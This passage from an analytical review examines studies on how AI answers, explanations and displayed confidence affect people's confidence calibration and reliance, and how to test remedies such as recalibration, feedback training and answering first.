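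Self-rated technical understanding is only weakly related to overestimation, since a correlation of 0.2 means it accounts for about 4% of the variation. Someone one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire would overestimate by about 0.7 problems more than the average person, who overestimates by 3.5 to 3.8. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical assessment, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical use. Of these four, only the 0.14 was statistically significant.

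The data also don't show that AI literacy causes overestimation, as the word "brings" implies. People rated their own literacy, so someone who tends to think well of herself will report both more knowledge of AI and a higher estimate of her score. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The most useful check would be whether people who claim to know a lot about AI also overestimate their scores when they work alone, which would mean the link has nothing to do with using AI. The study can't test this because the group without AI didn't get the literacy questionnaire.

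In Study 2, higher self-rated technical understanding also went with a slightly lower AUC (a correlation of −0.21), but in Study 1 the correlation was only −0.10 and could have been due to chance. Neither study found that people who rated themselves as more literate solved noticeably more problems. These results give little reason to think that such people judge their work with AI better, but they don't show that learning about AI makes anyone's judgment worse.

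### Seeing an AI's answer with no explanation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that AI help increased overconfidence. They used algorithm-generated yes/no reasoning questions, so the answers were unlikely to be in language models' training data. In a first experiment, people without AI help got 66% right but were 70% confident on average, making them overconfident by 4 percentage points.

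In a second experiment, people answered each question and stated the probability that they were right. One group then saw a language model's answer (from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1), another saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new. Everyone could then revise their answer and probability. The control group shows how much people change their minds just because they are asked twice, an effect Cohen and colleagues couldn't separate out in their staged puzzle study.

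Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points when they saw the model's confidence as well. Their stated confidence must therefore have risen by about 10 or 11 points when they saw only the answer, and by about 13 to 15 points when they saw both. The models were themselves overconfident by 20 points or more, so showing their confidence gave people a misleadingly high number to move towards.

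No one in this experiment saw an explanation, so all of this is an effect of the answer.

Accuracy and overconfidence rose among people who had been less sure of their initial answers. For those whose initial confidence was below the median, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the AI's confidence, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points. Neither measure changed for people who started above the median, whom Sun and colleagues call "immovable". This may be partly because their confidence had less room to rise on the scale. But people who reported 100% confidence in the first experiment were right only 81% of the time, so reconsidering could have improved their accuracy.

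Sun and colleagues say that the AI's answer nearly tripled the overconfidence of unsure people. They appear to use the average overconfidence of 4 points as the baseline, but the least sure people started lower. In the first experiment, people who said 50% were right 54% of the time, so they were underconfident by 4 points. If the AI's answer added 7 points of overconfidence for them too, they would be overconfident by 3 points and slightly better calibrated than before. If it added 14 points, they would be overconfident by 10 and clearly worse calibrated.

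The AI's answers improved people's accuracy only when the model was more than 90% confident. When it was less confident, people still became more overconfident.

Confidence rose by a similar amount here and in Study 2 of Fernandes and colleagues, although the two sets of results seem to conflict. In Study 2, people with access to ChatGPT were about 10 slider points more confident, and here, seeing a bare answer added 10 or 11 percentage points. The AI improved accuracy much more in Study 2, where people with ChatGPT got 18 percentage points more of the law problems right, which was more than the increase in confidence. On the yes/no questions here, the models were only about as accurate as the people, and accuracy rose by 6 or 7 points, so the rest of the added confidence was unjustified. The similar rise in confidence may be partly coincidence, because a slider point isn't exactly a percentage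 point. But it suggests a simple, testable hypothesis that people gain a fairly fixed amount of confidence from having an AI's answer, and that whether they become overconfident depends on how much the answer improves their accuracy.

### When added overconfidence outweighs better answers

If only correct answers matter, the participants in the second experiment were better off with the AI. Sun and colleagues modeled the case where people also decide how much to invest based on an answer. In their model, people who are too sure invest too much, and the loss can exceed what they gain from being right more often.

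A simplified example shows when this happens. A person is right 66% of the time and thinks she is right 70% of the time. With the AI's answers, she is right 72% of the time and thinks she is right 80% of the time. For each answer, someone offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right, and she buys it whenever its price in cents is below her percentage confidence.

| Price of the ticket | Average result without AI | Average result with AI |
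|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | Buys, gains 16 cents | Buys, gains 22 cents |
| 68 cents | Buys, loses 2 cents | Buys, gains 4 cents |
| 76 cents | Refuses, breaks even | Buys, loses 4 cents |
| 85 cents | Refuses, breaks even | Refuses, breaks even |

The AI leaves her worse off only at prices between 72 and 80 cents. If prices were spread evenly between zero and a dollar, she would earn about 4 cents more per offer with the AI. The AI would hurt her if most of her decisions fell in that narrow range, where a small change in confidence changes what she does. In the full model too, overconfidence can do more damage when investment responds more strongly to perceived chances.

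The model also implies, less obviously, that AI help can make people worse off even if it improves their accuracy and adds no overconfidence. If the AI raised the same person's accuracy to 72% and her confidence to 76%, leaving her 4 points overconfident as before, she would pay 74 cents for a ticket worth 72 cents. Without the AI, she would have refused to buy at that price. In the version by Sun and colleagues, this happens because better answers encourage larger investments and each additional unit costs more than the last, so the same error in confidence causes a larger loss.

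Sun and colleagues conclude that AI help may not improve people's welfare on reasoning tasks. But given the effects they measured, the harm depends on people's decisions being very sensitive to their confidence. For someone whose stakes vary widely, the gain in accuracy probably matters more than this harm.

### Delegating judgement, and memory as well

In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked without support. Those who delegated only the judgement were overconfident, but those who delegated both memory and judgement were underconfident.

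The first result fits the idea that people who let AI do their thinking miss the signs that a question is hard. The second is harder to reconcile with that idea, because people who let AI do more of the work should notice even fewer of those signs.

Accuracy may have changed more than confidence did. In an invented example, unaided people are 70% confident and 70% accurate. With AI help on the judgement, they are 85% confident and 75% accurate, so they are overconfident by 10 points. If the AI also keeps track of the facts of the case, they might be 80% confident and 90% accurate. They are then underconfident by 10 points, although they are more confident and more accurate than people with no help. Alternatively, people who contributed almost nothing may have felt less sure of the result. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing average confidence and average accuracy across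 the groups, as well as the gap between them.

Whether people are overconfident or underconfident affects what they do next. Underconfident people tend to defer to automated advice even when they shouldn't, so a system that leaves its users underconfident isn't necessarily safer than one that leaves them overconfident.

### Two experiments in which explanations made no difference

None of these experiments compared the same AI answer with and without an explanation. Two experiments from 2026 did, and neither found that the explanation affected people's confidence in their own decisions.

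*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), reprinted in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that people could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The third group instead saw a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

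Average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 (p = 0.65). The test statistic implies that individual participants' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the 95% confidence interval for each difference between groups extends about 0.2 points either way. These intervals are compatible with a small increase in confidence, but not with an increase of half a point.

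People also rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's displayed certainty was above 50% than when it was below. Their ratings were slightly higher when they had used the documents (5.82) than when they hadn't (5.62).

People opened all the documents 83% of the time without explanations, but only 55% and 57% of the time in the two groups with them. So people with explanations felt equally sure after looking at less evidence. This is less worrying because the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's wrong verdicts (32% with the explanation of uncertainty, 39% with the explanation of the verdict and 36% with neither). Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents may have protected people, and that explanations tied to specific passages made errors easier to notice. Every group had the documents, however, so the experiment can't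 show what would happen without them.

The confidence measure limits the result further. People chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, then rated their confidence in that choice, not in whether the claim was true. They chose more research 45% of the time, and a person can be certain that she needs to do more research. An explanation could have made some people surer of the AI's prediction and others surer that they should look further, and the average rating wouldn't distinguish between them.

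The second experiment, reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), took place in a hospital and tested a system that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses each saw six suggestions without explanations and six with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The order varied between people.

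| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of looking time spent on the AI's advice | 19% | 24% |
| Share of looking time spent on the shift plan | 73% | 65% |

The difference in confidence could easily be chance (p = 0.89), but with only 16 people, the experiment is much less informative than the fact-checking one. If each person's two ratings were moderately correlated, the true effect could be about half a point in either direction, and the experiment would probably have missed an increase like the one Cohen and colleagues found with puzzles. The same people did show a large effect in an earlier task, where a display of the uncertainty in staffing forecasts lowered average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94, even though many people misread the display.

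The eye-tracking figures resemble the pattern in the fact-checking experiment. With explanations, managers spent a larger share of their time on the AI's advice and a smaller share on the plan it was meant to improve. They felt about equally sure with or without explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. They may be right, but no suggestion had an official right answer, so nobody can tell whether the managers checked enough.

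The most confident participants also accepted the fewest suggestions. Their confidence probably came more from trust in their own scheduling experience than from trust in the AI. In a group like this, an explanation that made people trust the AI more could make them less confident when they rejected its advice.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Task | Comparison | Measure of confidence | Did the study vary the explanation? | Result |
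|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 1 | Law school logic problems | An earlier sample without AI | Estimated score; slider | No | Overestimate of 3.5 problems |
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 2 | The same problems | A new group without AI | Estimated score; slider | No | Same overestimate with and without AI |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes/no reasoning questions | People who revised without AI | Probability | No | 4.2 or 7.6 points more overconfidence |
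| *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* | Diagnosis | People without support | Confidence against accuracy | No, it varied the amount of support | Overconfidence or underconfidence |
| Warren and colleagues | Fact-checking | Same AI output without an explanation | Rating from 1 to 7 | Yes | No detectable change in confidence |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Nurse scheduling | Same people without explanations | Rating from 1 to 7 | Yes | No detectable change in confidence |

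The experiments that compared confidence with accuracy didn't vary the explanation, and the two that varied the explanation used ratings that can't be checked against a true value. ChatGPT's replies to the law problems probably included reasons, but no group saw its answers without them. These studies therefore can't show whether an explanation makes people more overconfident about their own answers than the AI's answer alone does. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and its medical students were equally overconfident with and without explanations.

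The tasks also differed in what people could base their confidence on besides the AI's reasons. Fact-checkers had documents, and ward managers had the whole shift plan and years of experience. These null results are therefore weak evidence about a person who has only a chatbot's reply to go on.

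## Reducing overconfidence and checking that the remedy worked

If people's confidence exceeds their accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, a warning that makes them lower every confidence rating by 15 points removes their average overconfidence. It doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong, because they are still most confident in the same answers as before.

### The test a remedy must pass

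In the earlier example, persuasive explanations left a person 95% confident in ten of an AI's answers, eight of which were right, and 75% confident in ten others, six of which were right. Checking an answer costs 3 dollars and always catches an error, while a missed error costs 10 dollars, so a check is worthwhile when she is less than 70% confident. The table compares three hypothetical remedies.

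| Remedy | Mean overconfidence | AUC | Cost of checks and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 0.62 | $60 |
| She lowers every reply by 15 points | 0 | 0.62 | $50 |
| She learns that the AI is 70% accurate and always says 70% | 0 | 0.50 | $60 |
| She becomes 90% sure of ten answers (nine right) and 50% sure of ten (five right) | 0 | 0.74 | $40 |

All three remedies remove her average overconfidence, but only the last one helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Lowering every reply still saves 10 dollars, because her 75% replies drop below the level at which she starts checking. If she always had time for exactly ten checks, she would pick the same ten before and after lowering her replies, and find the same four errors. A good remedy therefore has to improve discrimination or decisions as well as average confidence.

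Designers can change the explanation itself, by making it two-sided or by matching its wording to the model's confidence. They can also leave the explanation as it is and display the AI's confidence, train the user, or slow the user down.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence score beside each answer could help people decide which answers to doubt, even if they can't judge the explanation. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) with 184 people and 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five options. People answered alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that ten of the 20 were right. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% of puzzles right.

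On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the suggestion's accuracy (high when the suggestion was right, low when it was wrong). On seven, the labels were reversed and therefore misleading. The other five suggestions were labelled medium confidence.

| | Fitting labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after the suggestion | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
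| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias compares how often people dropped a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. A value of 0.46 means that roughly 46 people dropped it for every 100 who kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer after right advice with how often they corrected it. When right advice carried a low-confidence label, about six people kept their wrong answer for each one who corrected it.

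Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" for confidence labels that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but that property is called discrimination. Real confidence scores can't separate answers perfectly, and even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about one in five of the answers it gives 80% confidence, so its users will always see some confident errors.

The paper suggests that people may have sensed which labels were misleading. A simpler explanation is that they followed confident advice and ignored unconfident advice. Automation bias was 0.14 for both fitting labels and low-confidence labels, because both figures describe the same cases of wrong advice with low confidence. People rated suggestions with fitting labels as slightly more useful, but whether the label showed high or low confidence mattered more (2.48 for high and 1.87 for low). The fitting and misleading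 labels also came with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may account for some of the differences.

Everyone saw labels, so the experiment can't show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Are You Really Sure?* They asked 94 participants to predict whether each of 20 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's prediction with or without its confidence. The AI's confidence averaged 90% for ten of the Americans and 60% for the other ten. Its predictions were correct for nine of the first group and six of the second.

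The scores were therefore well calibrated and informative, but they didn't significantly improve people's accuracy or the calibration of their confidence. People who saw the scores followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. This may be because the scores gave them little to act on. On a yes/no question, an answer with 60% confidence is still more likely right than wrong, and people working alone on this task are right only slightly more than 60% of the time.

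### When the AI's confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can compensate for a badly calibrated AI. In their first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

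People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points after they saw the well-calibrated AI's answers, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

In a second experiment, another 126 people learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and practised on ten photographs with feedback. Of the people with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised the problem. They followed wrong advice 32% of the time, compared with 41% in the first experiment, but they also rejected right advice 80% of the time, compared with 73%. Their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the gain in the first experiment. The warning seems to have worked like the 15-point reduction, making people more suspicious of all the AI's answers. The comparison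 is imperfect because the researchers ran the experiments separately and didn't randomly assign people between them.

It is better to correct the model's confidence scores before users see them. A standard method, isotonic regression, compares the scores with outcomes on a separate set of cases and fits a curve that never falls as the scores rise. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, applied it to a rain-forecasting model and reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008. But a curve that never falls can't move a low score above a high one. If a model's scores are as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones, recalibration can correct its average confidence but can't show users which answers to doubt. Displaying confidence therefore helps only if the model's scores tend to be lower when it is wrong.

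### Adjusting the numbers for how people use them

People may also misjudge a sound probability. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. Nizri and colleagues used this formula for the weight that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They set γ to 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At this value, people treat a displayed 90% like 79% and a displayed 10% like 17%. The remedy inverts the formula. If the true probability is 79%, the screen shows 90% so that people treat it as 79%.

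The researchers tested the method on 150 people who planned outdoor activities around rain forecasts and 175 who decided on loans. In each experiment, separate groups saw the original scores, the calibrated scores, the calibrated scores with the adjustment, and two other versions. Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions followed the model's predictions. In both experiments, the correlation between actions and predictions was significantly higher with calibration and the adjustment than with calibration alone. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between these groups.

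A higher correlation doesn't show that people made better decisions, and the paper doesn't compare the groups' decision accuracy. The adjustment may also make stated confidence less accurate. To make people act on a true probability of 90%, the screen has to show 97%. Anyone who believes and repeats that number is 7 points overconfident. A designer has to choose between showing the true probability and showing a number that produces the intended action, and users who discover the adjustment may stop trusting the display.

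Anyone who tries the method should also calculate the adjustment numerically, because the paper's shortcut formula, as printed, turns a true probability of 95% into a displayed probability above 100%.

### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

The confidence an AI displays can also affect how sure people are of their own unaided answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people each made 120 income predictions in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and with an AI in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its displayed confidence averaged 80.4%. In the second round, people stated their confidence in their own answer to each question before they saw the AI's, so the AI could influence that confidence only through earlier questions.

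People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the second round, then moved part of the way back in the third, when the AI was gone. Their accuracy didn't change significantly and averaged about 64% without the AI's help. In the second round, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and whose confidence rises from 70% to 75% goes from 6 points overconfident to 11.

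People's confidence drifted toward the AI's whether they made the final decision themselves or only watched the AI decide. The drift was weaker among people who learned after each question whether they had been right. In the third round, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer significantly different from the gap in the first round.

The paper also reports that more confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but not in the second (0.06) or third (0.03). A rough calculation suggests that this decline could be due to chance.

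The evidence for drift has two gaps. No group did all three rounds without an AI, and no group saw the AI's answers without its confidence. Most people started below 80%, so anything that made them more confident, such as practice, would also have moved them closer to the AI. The researchers cite against this explanation the fact that some people who started above 80% came down, but regression to the mean would bring some of them down anyway. A better test would randomly assign people to an AI that shows an average confidence of either 65% or 90%, then compare how confident they are when they work alone.

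### Training people to judge their own answers

Ma and colleagues tried to calibrate people's confidence directly. In an experiment without AI, 241 people made 20 income predictions each, in four groups. Before stating their confidence, one group had to "think the opposite" by naming features that favoured the other prediction and the most likely reason they might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group first made 20 practice predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. They then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. The fourth group had no training.

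Thinking the opposite and practising with feedback both lowered ECE compared with no training, but betting didn't. The rules of the bet may explain why. A right prediction won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so the best choice was the same for anyone more than 50% sure, as with the bet that Hu and Simmons offered.

All three trained groups were also more accurate than the untrained group. This makes the lower ECE harder to interpret, because ECE can fall when accuracy rises toward unchanged confidence. The feedback group had also seen the right answers to 20 extra examples, so they may have learned more about incomes than about how to judge their own accuracy.

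In the next experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half practised with feedback first. They were more accurate and rejected correct advice less often than the others, but accepted wrong advice about as often. They were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, and seeing those answers didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

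People who had practised were also more likely to go with the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. Their accuracy therefore depended more on the quality of the AI's confidence. They made fewer errors when that confidence fitted the AI's answer and more when it was misleading.

### A follow-up that looked at thinking style

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, gave 159 people similar feedback training on 20 income predictions, then had them make another 20 without feedback. A third worked alone, a third saw the AI's answer and confidence after giving their own, and a third got a form of AI help that depended on their training results.

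| Group | Accuracy in training | Accuracy afterwards | ECE in training | ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AI after own answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Personalised AI | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

People who worked alone were no better calibrated after the training than during it. The training may still have worked, because they got feedback throughout the first 20 predictions and may have improved early on. The study had no untrained group to compare them with.

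After the middle group saw the AI's answers, their accuracy rose by 7 points and their average ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The lower ECE may reflect copying, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have had a very low ECE. The group's average is also lower than the 0.11 that chance produced in the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated person.

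Among the overconfident people in this group, final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time. When the AI was wrong, 86% of their final answers were wrong too, though some of these people would have made the same mistakes alone. Following an AI that is right 75% of the time is sensible for someone who is right 62% of the time, and the AI's confidence scores were informative. But the improvement in calibration came from the AI, so it would disappear if the AI became overconfident or if people had to work without it.

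The personalised help was nearly the same for everyone. The researchers classed people as overconfident if their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than 5 points, and 46 of the 53 people in this group were overconfident and at least as confident as the AI. Those 46 all got the same arrangement, which showed the AI's answer immediately when the AI was confident and only after their own answer when it wasn't. The classification was also unreliable, because with only 20 predictions, luck would put a perfectly calibrated person outside the 5-point limit about half the time or more.

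Cau and Spano also compared people by thinking style. People high in need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy demanding mental work, estimated their own accuracy about 7 points higher than other people estimated theirs, but they were no more accurate and no better calibrated. People high in actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view, were about 4 points more accurate and rejected the AI's right answers less often. They may also have accepted its wrong answers more often (p = 0.053), so part of their advantage may come from following the AI more. These results give no clear reason to choose a different remedy for each thinking style.

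### Slowing people down

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may help people notice that a question is hard. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition, who are inclined to think hard anyway, more than they helped others.

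Later results are less favourable to answering first. Cau and Spano cite several studies from 2024 in which people who answered first became more accurate partly because they agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. People who answered first also followed more of the AI's wrong predictions in the dropout-prediction study by Spillner and colleagues.

Committing to an answer doesn't seem to make people stick to it. In Cau and Spano's study, overconfident people who answered first still switched to the AI's answer in 59% of disagreements. In the study by Ma and colleagues, which used the same kind of task, people who had practised with feedback switched in only 27%. They were more accurate to begin with, so they had less reason to switch. Answering first may therefore help mainly when people's own answers are good.

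Prompts that force people to reflect have better evidence for an effect on confidence itself, since thinking the opposite lowered ECE. But people who had to think the opposite found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups did, and they tended to like it less. The untrained group was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the groups that thought the opposite or practised with feedback did. A designer who used these self-ratings to choose a remedy would therefore have chosen none.

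Slowing people down only when the AI is unsure saves effort on easy questions. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier system that did this by adjusting the time people had for a decision to the AI's confidence. However, this approach gives no protection against the AI's confident errors, which people are most likely to accept.

Another approach uses explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Cau and Spano describe a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which these explanations improved people's later decisions without the AI and didn't reduce their accuracy when they used it. People still followed some of the AI's wrong answers.

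### How to test a remedy before adopting it

1. Decide in advance what the remedy must improve and by how much. An example is an AUC at least 0.05 higher, with no loss of accuracy.
2. Assign people at random to the current design, the remedy, or the current design with a one-line caution such as "This AI is right about 70% of the time." If the remedy does no better than the caution, it isn't worth a more expensive design.
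3. Give every group the same questions and AI answers, including some confident errors, because a remedy that works by making people copy the AI will fail on those.
4. Ask for people's confidence in both the AI's answer and their own final answer. Let people pay a small amount to check an answer, and record what they check and how long they take.
5. Compare mean overconfidence, AUC and the total cost of checks and missed errors. If confidence fell equally for the AI's right and wrong answers, the remedy only made people more cautious. If people's individual AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the study needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.
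6. Finish with a set of questions that people answer without the AI or the remedy, and repeat it after a few weeks of normal use. This shows whether people have learned something and whether their own confidence has drifted toward the AI's.
7. Compare the benefit with the time it takes. A prompt that adds 30 seconds to each of 100 decisions costs 50 minutes. If it prevents four errors, it saves time only when an error takes more than 12.5 minutes to put right.
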